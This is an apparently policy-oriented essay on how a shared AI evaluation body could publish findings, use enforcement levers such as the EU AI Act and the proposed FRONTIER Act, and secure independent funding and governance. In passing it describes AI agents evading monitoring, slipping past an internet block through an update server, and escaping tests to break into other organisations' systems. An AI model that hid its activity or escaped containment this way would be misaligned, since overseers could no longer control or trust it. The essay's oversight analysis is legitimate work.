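In an invented example, a shared body finds that a developer's monitoring system does not cover agents that run overnight jobs. On 1 February it recommends monitoring those agents in real time by 1 April, and asks for an answer within 30 days. The developer replies that it "takes monitoring extremely seriously" and will keep the matter under review. The body sends the letter back because the developer has neither accepted the recommendation nor given a reason for rejecting it. It warns that unless the developer does one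 or the other, it will publish the recommendation on 3 March, marked "no answer".

In its next letter, the developer rejects the recommendation, saying that real-time monitoring would slow the overnight jobs by a fifth. It offers to cut those agents off from the internet instead. The body accepts on the condition that it can test the block. In two of 40 attempts, the test agents still get online through a server that delivers software updates. The developer closes that route, the body repeats the test, and none of the agents gets through. The body then publishes the letters and both sets of results, leaving out the details of the server.

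In this example, the developer had to replace a reassuring phrase with a claim that the body could test. Companies will often prefer the reassuring phrase. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to comply with a governance code or explain why they don't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in a 2010 study that companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations, and some gave none. An AI body would therefore need the right to reject an inadequate explanation publicly. It should also make only a few important recommendations, because a developer that receives 200 will assign someone to write routine refusals.

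### Dangerous details

If METR had published the fault it found at Anthropic before the company fixed it, someone could have learned from the report how to hide an agent's activity. An agent with internet access might even have found the report. A shared body should therefore withhold working instructions for exploiting a fault until the developer has had time to fix it, and sometimes permanently.

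A shared body can still publish a good deal of information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving different readers different versions of an evaluation report. The assessed company and the body that oversees the evaluators would receive the full report. A business using the model would learn how the model performed in that business's setting, without receiving the developer's trade secrets. Others would get anonymous information about common failures across many evaluations. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limitations.

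The overseer's copy matters most because it lets the overseer settle disputes over whether a finding is too dangerous to publish. SAFA would need to appoint an independent overseer.

### Whether publication punishes candour

A developer that gives evaluators more access will usually look worse. If one company gives them eleven weeks and they find twelve problems, while another gives them ten days and they find two, a newspaper could easily report that the first company was six times as dangerous. Other developers would learn to give less access.

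The body can reduce this problem by publishing, alongside its findings, what access each developer gave or refused, and by declining to rank companies that it couldn't examine equally well. It could also record which problems each developer had already found and disclosed. But journalists and competitors may ignore these distinctions.

Confidentiality is therefore better for information that only the developer can volunteer, such as details of a near miss. When a public-interest group sought reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government could withhold them, partly because companies would otherwise stop supplying such information. That argument is much weaker for results from the body's own tests, which a developer can't suppress by being less candid, so the body should publish them.

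### Whether competition makes publication pointless

Public criticism has changed AI products before, though a developer in a close race may still decide that a bad report would hurt it less than a delay. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit showed that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when researchers tested the systems again a year later, the companies named in the audit had substantially reduced their errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, did much worse than those companies in the second. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvement, but nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's systems in 2018, so they may have been improving too.

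The evidence from safety ratings is less encouraging. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored developers' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria in 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that Meta overtook Google DeepMind, which had earlier scored twice as high. DeepMind responded that the report didn't consider all its safety work. Because SaferAI rated only documents, a company can raise its score without changing how it trains its models.

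Poor grades also don't seem to embarrass companies for long. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, graded eight developers, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+ (Scripps News' *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* (2025)). Seven months later, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a new outside review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols.

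Whether a developer acts on a finding probably depends more on how burdensome the remedy is than on the grade. Correcting face-analysis software improved a product that the companies were already trying to sell. A developer will usually also fix a monitoring gap if its engineers can close it in a day. But a published report is unlikely to persuade a developer to postpone a flagship model by a month unless customers delay their purchases or a government threatens to intervene.

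## Penalties and incentives that others apply

A shared AI evaluation body usually can't punish a developer that ignores its findings, but governments, customers, insurers and cloud providers can. The European Commission, for example, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Even a fine that large may not persuade a company to delay an important model if the company expects to escape punishment.

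### When complying pays

A developer that cares only about money complies with a rule when

C < pL + M

Here C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that someone finds and punishes a breach, L is the penalty, and M is the value of benefits that only compliant companies receive, such as government contracts.

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $60 billion, and its new model fails a safety test. Fixing the fault would delay the release and cost the company $400 million. Releasing the model anyway would risk a fine of 3% of revenue, or $1.8 billion, but the company puts the chance of paying it at 10%. The expected fine is therefore $180 million, so the company will refuse to delay unless complying brings other benefits worth more than $220 million.

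A shared body could change this decision without controlling the company's budget. If it sent its test results to the regulator, a breach would be harder to hide, and once p passed about 22%, the expected fine alone would outweigh the cost of the delay. Testing earlier would reduce C by leaving time for a fix before the planned release. Holding competitors to the same rule would also reduce C, because much of the cost of a delay comes from losing customers to them. Raising M enough is harder, because M measures profit, not sales. At a profit margin of 20%, the company would need more than $1.1 billion in extra contracts to gain $220 million.

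The formula leaves out several things that reduce the expected fine. Three per cent is a ceiling, so the actual fine may be much smaller, and the company may pay it only after years of litigation. If the company discounts future payments at 10% a year, a fine of $1.8 billion paid in four years is equivalent to about $1.2 billion today, which cuts the expected fine to about $120 million. The company can also lower p by lobbying or by keeping poor records.

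Other omitted factors make compliance more attractive. A regulator may order the company to withdraw the model as well as pay a fine. The fault may injure people and lead to lawsuits. Some executives obey the law on principle, and some engineers would resign rather than release something they thought dangerous.

### Who can act, and on whose findings

| Lever | Who acts | Whose findings count | From when |
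|---|---|---|---|
| EU corrective measures and fines | European Commission | Its AI Office's, or those of experts it appoints | 2 August 2026 |
| US export controls on a model | Commerce Department | Its own | Used in June 2026 |
| Fines under the FRONTIER Act | Federal and state attorneys general, through the courts | Auditors', licensed verifiers' or the government's | Not law; first audits due a year after enactment |
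| Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary's, sometimes after a verifier's warning | Not law |
| Protection from lawsuits under California's SB 813 | Courts | Certifiers approved by the state | Proposed in 2025 |
| Government purchasing | The agency buying the model | Any evaluator the agency accepts | Proposed for a shared body's standards |
| Insurance and cloud contracts | Insurers and cloud companies | Any evaluator they accept | Whenever they write it into a contract |

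A shared body would have a role in any of these only if it persuaded someone else to rely on its work, or if a law required them to.

### Corrective measures and fines in the European Union

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the current text of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer:

- take measures to comply with its general duties under the Act
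- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU
- restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

These requests are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The European Commission's *Article 101* page puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with annual revenue below €500 million.

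The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must first show the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

A shared body could be useful before any of this happens. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office can hold a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. A developer might commit to fixing a fault and letting the shared body retest the model. If the Commission made that commitment binding, the developer's promise to a private organisation would also be a legal duty.

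The Commission hasn't fined an AI developer under these rules yet. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of the year, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

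Some legal experts think these incidents fall under the Act's exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. If the courts agree with the experts, Europe's largest penalty won't apply to some of the incidents that most worry evaluators.

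The Commission's record with social media and online shops suggests that p could be low. It has supervised large platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, since April 2023. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach but only three companies fined: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). Some of the other cases are still open, and the Commission has closed some after a company made concessions, so 3 in 20 isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of punishment. The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. But AI developers replace their models every few months, so by the end of a three-year case, hardly anyone would still be using the model concerned.

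Tension with the United States could slow the Commission further. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and formal proceedings could add to the tension, according to Bloomberg.

### Audit and certification bills in the states

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private certifiers. A developer could then use a model's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would increase M, perhaps by a lot for a company that expected large lawsuits. But people harmed by a wrongly certified model might get nothing, and developers would be tempted to look for the most lenient certifier.

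AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and that the public be able to report auditors' misconduct. A register would make dishonest auditors easier to expose, but it wouldn't make developers act on an audit.

In spring 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes as a measure to increase transparency and accountability in the largest AI models. Large states can create incentives because developers don't want to lose customers there, but the federal government can obstruct state legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill requiring safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote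 that it was "categorically opposed".

### The White House Accord and the Fable 5 order

In 2026 the US government tried both a voluntary agreement and a compulsory order. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary agreement, the White House Accord of 29 September. NPR reports that they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The Accord provides no penalty, so L in the formula is zero. Its main reward is the government's goodwill, which the companies may keep even if they do little. The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that deceived its customers about its safety work, but it would have to prove that the company's statements were misleading, which is hard when the promises are vague.

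Voluntary terms leave evaluators in a weak position. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, wrote in its disclosure form that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. It got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

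The Commerce Department had acted much more forcefully on 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that provided only for voluntary access to new models. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans.

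The government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. The government didn't publish the order (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)). It ended the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

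The Fable 5 order worked without a standing evaluation body because Anthropic faced serious legal penalties if it disobeyed. But outsiders had no published test or threshold for judging whether the order was justified, and other developers couldn't tell what would get their own models banned. A shared body could have repeated the alleged attack on Fable 5's safeguards within days and told the government and Anthropic whether it succeeded. It could also have tested Anthropic's fix, which would have given the government a clear reason to lift the order.

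Export controls are also an awkward tool for this purpose because they restrict foreigners' access, which offers little protection against an American criminal or a model that escapes from a test conducted by American staff. Anthropic objected to the procedure, not to the idea of blocking a release. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company supported a legal power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

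### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal for such a process in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. The text in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Each of these would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, and the procedure would run as follows:

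1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report on the developer's management of catastrophic risks to the developer and the department simultaneously. The report covers models used only inside the company too.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do about each recommended correction.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
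4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

A somewhat larger group of developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could sue too.

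This penalty might do little to deter the hypothetical developer with $60 billion in revenue. At $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 400 days to cost as much as the delay, even if punishment were certain. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which is probably the stronger threat. The bill sets no fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendation, although it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

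The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power over imminent catastrophic risks. A verifier that found one would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding. The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, so the invented developer could lose $400 million in 40 days. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court.

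These orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a response to the Fable 5 order, but it might not have prevented that order. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, and an administration could still use export controls if it gave a reason that fell short of that definition.

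Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks, partly because it relies on licensed verifiers and avoids fixing technical standards in law. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. Because the bill would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits, the threat of losing a licence would have to provide nearly all of their incentive to be strict.

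SAFA probably couldn't get a licence, because verifiers would have to show they are independent of the AI industry. It could still influence the system through its standards. Developers would have to explain how their safety frameworks use widely accepted industry practices, and they could be fined for not following those frameworks. A developer that wrote SAFA's test protocol into its framework would be legally bound to use it.

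The bill is far from becoming law. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. The original would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The new version would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but Trahan had released only an outline by late November. Even the new Democratic majorities will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

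A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

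### Three executives on blocking a release

Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman disagree about who should be able to block a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each man's proposal to an existing institution. Amodei wants a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the start. Hassabis wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an American-led international forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Its members would pressure others by controlling access to frontier models and markets.

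The best argument for Amodei's approach is that a fine comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe or an open-weight release that nobody can reverse. His approach would also make p very high for public releases, since everyone can see whether a company has launched a model without permission. Secret internal use would remain hard to detect. The main danger is that officials would block models for political reasons or on poor evidence, and the Fable 5 order makes that easy to imagine.

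Hassabis's voluntary stage would let testers find out whether their tests work before anyone loses money because of them. But the developers most likely to cut corners are also the most likely to stay out, so the body would at first learn mainly about the companies with the least need for outside testing. The voluntary stage should have a fixed end date, because companies that find it comfortable will always have a reason to extend it.

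Altman's forum addresses a problem that a purely American agency can't solve, because a model trained in another country can still attack American computers. But the IAEA depends on governments to punish anyone. In 2006 its board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions later that year. An AI forum would need a similar agreement among governments about what to do with its findings. Its other source of pressure, withholding American models, would weaken as open-weight models caught up.

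These proposals could be combined. Congress could give an agency a narrow emergency power immediately, while a standards body spent a year or two developing tests for ordinary releases. An international forum would take longest and could adopt tests that had already worked in one country.

### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy a model without creating a new regulator. Thomas suggests that the executive branch could require companies seeking federal contracts to meet a shared body's standards, once CAISI had approved those standards. This is only a proposal, but federal agencies already buy other technology in a similar way. Under the FedRAMP programme, independent assessors test the security of cloud services, and agencies use the results when they decide what to buy. In November 2025 the Defense Department began phasing cybersecurity assessments into its contracts, and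 private assessors carry out some of these assessments.

States could do the same. Even the original FRONTIER Act would have left them free to set rules for their own AI purchases, so California could require a shared body's test report from any developer that wanted to sell to the state.

Governments would find it hard to refuse to buy from a developer because very few companies make the best models. An agency that excluded one of them would have to use a worse or more expensive product, and its staff would probably ask for an exemption. The contracts may also be too small to matter to a company with $60 billion in revenue. Governments would have more influence if banks, hospitals and other large customers adopted the same requirement, which would only involve adding a clause to their standard contracts.

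### Insurers and cloud providers

Insurers helped give Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body, a great deal of authority. It began testing electrical products in the 1890s with support from insurers worried about fires. It couldn't force manufacturers to submit products, but its mark became hard to do without in the United States as insurers, building inspectors and shops came to expect it.

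Something similar could happen with AI, though probably through developers' customers. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from businesses' general liability policies. An insurer could restore the cover for businesses that used a model with a good report from a shared body. Businesses would then have a financial reason to ask developers for such a report.

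Insurers have less direct influence over the largest developers. If the hypothetical developer paid $100 million a year for insurance and a good report earned it a 20% discount, it would save $20 million, less than a tenth of the benefit it would need to accept the delay. It could also pay for ordinary losses itself, and no insurer could cover a true catastrophe. Insurers also don't yet have much data on how often AI agents cause damage, so they would struggle to calculate a fair discount.

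A cloud provider could act much faster, since a developer can't run a model without computing capacity. Its contract could let it suspend a model that a shared body had found dangerous. But the biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. They would be reluctant to switch off their own models or a valuable customer's, and a rival would suspect their motives if they switched off its model. If they acted together, they would also face the same antitrust problems as a shared body. A developer with its own data centres could ignore them. Cloud providers are therefore more useful for enforcing a legal ban, such as Thomas's proposed ban on their hosting uncertified foreign models, than for deciding what to ban.

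### Developers that never join or that leave

A developer outside a shared body gains whenever the members delay a release, because it can sell to their customers in the meantime. Each member therefore loses more by complying, and members could leave one by one if the body asked for long delays. Meta has already rejected common safety standards, so SAFA would face this problem from the start.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act avoid it by covering companies whether or not they join anything, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same. Its emergency orders would also bind a company's affiliates and successors, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. A developer couldn't escape an order by moving the model to a subsidiary or renaming it.

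A company can still avoid a law by leaving the market. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Few companies would give up the whole European or American market permanently, but a developer might easily skip a small country. A group of small countries that accepted the same test report would be harder to skip than any one of them.

Members are most tempted to leave a body just after it has found something serious. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced the next month that it was withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A membership contract for developers should therefore require several months' notice of withdrawal. It should also preserve the body's rights, after a developer leaves, to obtain and publish information about any model or incident it was already examining.

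Members could also pay a deposit that they would lose if they released a model that had failed the body's tests. A deposit of $250 million would be enough to change the invented developer's decision. The release would be public, so the company would almost certainly lose the deposit. With the expected fine of $180 million, its expected loss would be $430 million, more than the $400 million cost of the delay. American courts generally won't enforce a contractual payment meant to punish, so the contract would have to justify the amount as a reasonable estimate of the harm to the other members.

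## The body's own money, board and staff

One developer's $250 million deposit would be about three and a half times what METR raised in commitments over six months of 2026. Evaluators are tiny compared with the companies they examine, and those companies are the obvious source of more money. A shared body with no control over developers' budgets could therefore come to depend on those budgets for its own funding. NPR describes evaluators as facing a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

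### What a developer can withdraw

A developer that hires an evaluator directly can let the contract lapse, and one that pays dues to a shared body can leave. If three members paid equal dues, one departure would remove a third of the body's income. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them could reduce its income as much by leaving.

A reserve would help the body keep operating if a developer left and stopped paying dues. If three developers each paid $20 million a year and one left, a reserve of $60 million, one year's budget, would cover the missing dues for three years. The body should ask for the reserve when its members join, because they are unlikely to offer it after a critical report.

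Evaluators can also depend on developers for free computing, which is easier to overlook than funding. AI companies charge for their models by the token, and running thousands of long tests uses a great many tokens. METR refuses money from AI companies but accepts a significant quantity of free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped supplying them, all of this work could suffer. Donors can reduce this dependence by paying for computing. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, specifically for Epoch's computing budget.

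An evaluation body with its own money still depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model, because only the developer has the model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post from METR's early years, explains that companies had given METR some non-public access and computing credits, but that it had no formal arrangements with them. A developer could therefore have ended that access without breaking a promise. Some evaluators now have contracts that make their access more secure.

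### Credit ratings before 2008

Until about 1970, credit-rating agencies such as Moody's earned most of their income by selling bond ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

The arrangement was especially harmful in the market for mortgage securities. A bank could show a planned security to several agencies, find out roughly how each would rate it, and give the business to the most generous. Much of this work came from a few banks, so a strict agency risked losing many deals at once. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities eventually lost the rating.

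House prices collapsed after 2006, so even an honest agency would have made some bad mistakes. An earlier change in who paid gives cleaner evidence. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but the difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging them too. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those that would bring higher fees.

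An AI evaluator paid by developers would have even fewer customers than the credit rating agencies had. It would also lack a long record of defaults like the one investors eventually used to tell which ratings had been wrong. A lenient judgement about a catastrophic risk might never be found to be wrong, because most models will cause no catastrophe even if their safeguards are poor.

### How payment affects auditors

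Auditors can favour a client without meaning to. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined the company had hired them were 30% more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules, although nobody was paying them for their opinion.

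Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year trial at 473 plants. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

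The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund, because the random assignment and repeat measurements may have mattered as much. But a shared AI body could adopt all three by randomly assigning evaluators to developers, paying the evaluators from a common fund, and having a second team repeat some of their tests.

The body should also stop evaluators from selling other services to the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, before Enron collapsed. Anthropic's business partnership with Accenture creates a similar temptation to go easy on a client.

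### Five ways to pay for evaluation

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the assessed developer | That developer | The evaluator softens its findings to win the next contract |
| Membership dues | Any member that can afford to leave | The body avoids rules that its members dislike |
| Compulsory levy on computing providers | The legislature | Companies lobby over the rate |
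| Public money | The government | Politicians reward or punish particular findings |
| Philanthropy | A few donors | The body adopts its donors' priorities |

Dues work best when members need the body or fear one another's accidents. The nuclear industry's INPO gets most of its money from its members and still gives some of them bad ratings. SAFA's members could leave much more easily than INPO's.

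Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, run by an independent nonprofit with advice from industry and civil society. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. Assessors would have to rotate between companies after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

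The fund would prevent a developer from directly rewarding a lenient assessor, but companies could still threaten to stop contributing. Rotation is also difficult because a new evaluator may need months to understand a developer's internal systems, and very few organisations are qualified to take over. Individual evaluators could rotate on a staggered schedule, so that new ones learn from colleagues who have already spent a year at the company.

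Thomas would have Congress impose a levy on providers of computing capacity, who would pass the cost on to their customers. Foreign developers and companies running open-weight models on American machines would then contribute, and no single developer would supply most of the money. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate. To illustrate with invented figures, a levy of 0.04% on $500 billion of computing would raise $200 million a year.

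A developer couldn't avoid the levy by leaving the body, but might do so by building its own data centres, unless the law counted these as providers. The United States has a similar levy for audit oversight. After Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors and made listed companies pay for it. SAFA couldn't impose a levy because it would have no power to tax.

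Public money means evaluators don't depend on developers for funding, but it exposes them to politics. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI. Thomas considers annual appropriations too unstable for a shared body. They also come with civil service pay limits, which make it hard to compete for engineers.

### METR's finances

METR shows how much an evaluation body can raise from philanthropy. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were reportedly $13.6 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay commitments over several years, but METR clearly has much more money than it did. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative that raised about $38 million for METR and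 the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024).

METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it was open to donations from AI companies' employees, though it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, and it took none from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

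Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. At that rate, METR's $71 million would pay a staff of 35 for about two years, before any computing costs. Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' annual capital spending in 2025 at up to $100 billion, and a company at the top of that range would spend $71 million in about six hours.

Money may not be METR's main constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes said the problem was talent, not money, when METR had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that for the field as a whole "the problem, as always, is money" and that evaluators need a viable business model (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Both could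 be right, since METR, the best-known evaluator, attracts donors that smaller groups can't, while all of them compete for the same few researchers.

The donors are also few. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and FAR.AI, another safety research group. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). Coefficient Giving also supports FAR.AI and gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. If one of these donors stopped giving, several evaluators would have to cut back at the same time.

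Critics also object to METR's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) lists David Sacks among those who question METR's independence. A donor who believes that AI could cause a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who agree, which is a bias opposite to a developer's. Some donors also have financial interests. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. A ban on gifts from a company's employees still allows gifts from its investors, so a shared body should publish its donors' stakes in developers and refuse money from anyone with a large stake.

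### Choosing and removing the board

A board can protect the body's staff from whoever pays them, if the payers don't control it. FINRA's board has 10 governors from industry and 12 public governors, who can't have a material business relationship with a member firm. Thomas would copy this arrangement for AI, with two or three more independent governors than industry ones.

That is a thin majority, because if FINRA's ten industry governors voted together, they would need only two public governors to join them. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which public representatives gradually acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention moves away from public priorities. A professor might join with no ties to AI companies, then advise an investment fund that owns shares in one, and later hope for a job at another. The board would still formally have a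 public majority. Checking governors' interests every year, not only at appointment, would catch some of these conflicts. Banning governors from working for a developer for two years after they leave would help with those that come from hoping for a later job.

Thomas wants member companies to elect the industry governors together, because a company with its own reserved seat can more easily push rules that hurt its rivals. But elections make little sense for a body with three members. He accepts that founders may each need a seat at first, with elections starting once membership passes a fixed number. SAFA could begin with three company seats and six independent ones. The companies would then need two independent votes to outvote the other four governors, as at FINRA, so seven or eight independents would be safer.

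Thomas proposes that a nominating committee with an independent majority put forward candidates for independent governor. Each candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors, and the government supervisor could veto a candidate. Industry would then find it hard to dismiss an independent governor as ignorant or hostile, but it could also keep out its most effective critics. A better compromise might be to let industry reject a limited number of candidates each year and require it to give reasons, so that it couldn't keep rejecting candidates until it got one who wouldn't challenge it.

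Who can remove board members matters as much as who appoints them. The President can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the private board to protect the body from politics. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Courts might not accept this limit on removal if they considered the body part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down rules that made it hard to remove members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, although Congress had called that board a private corporation.

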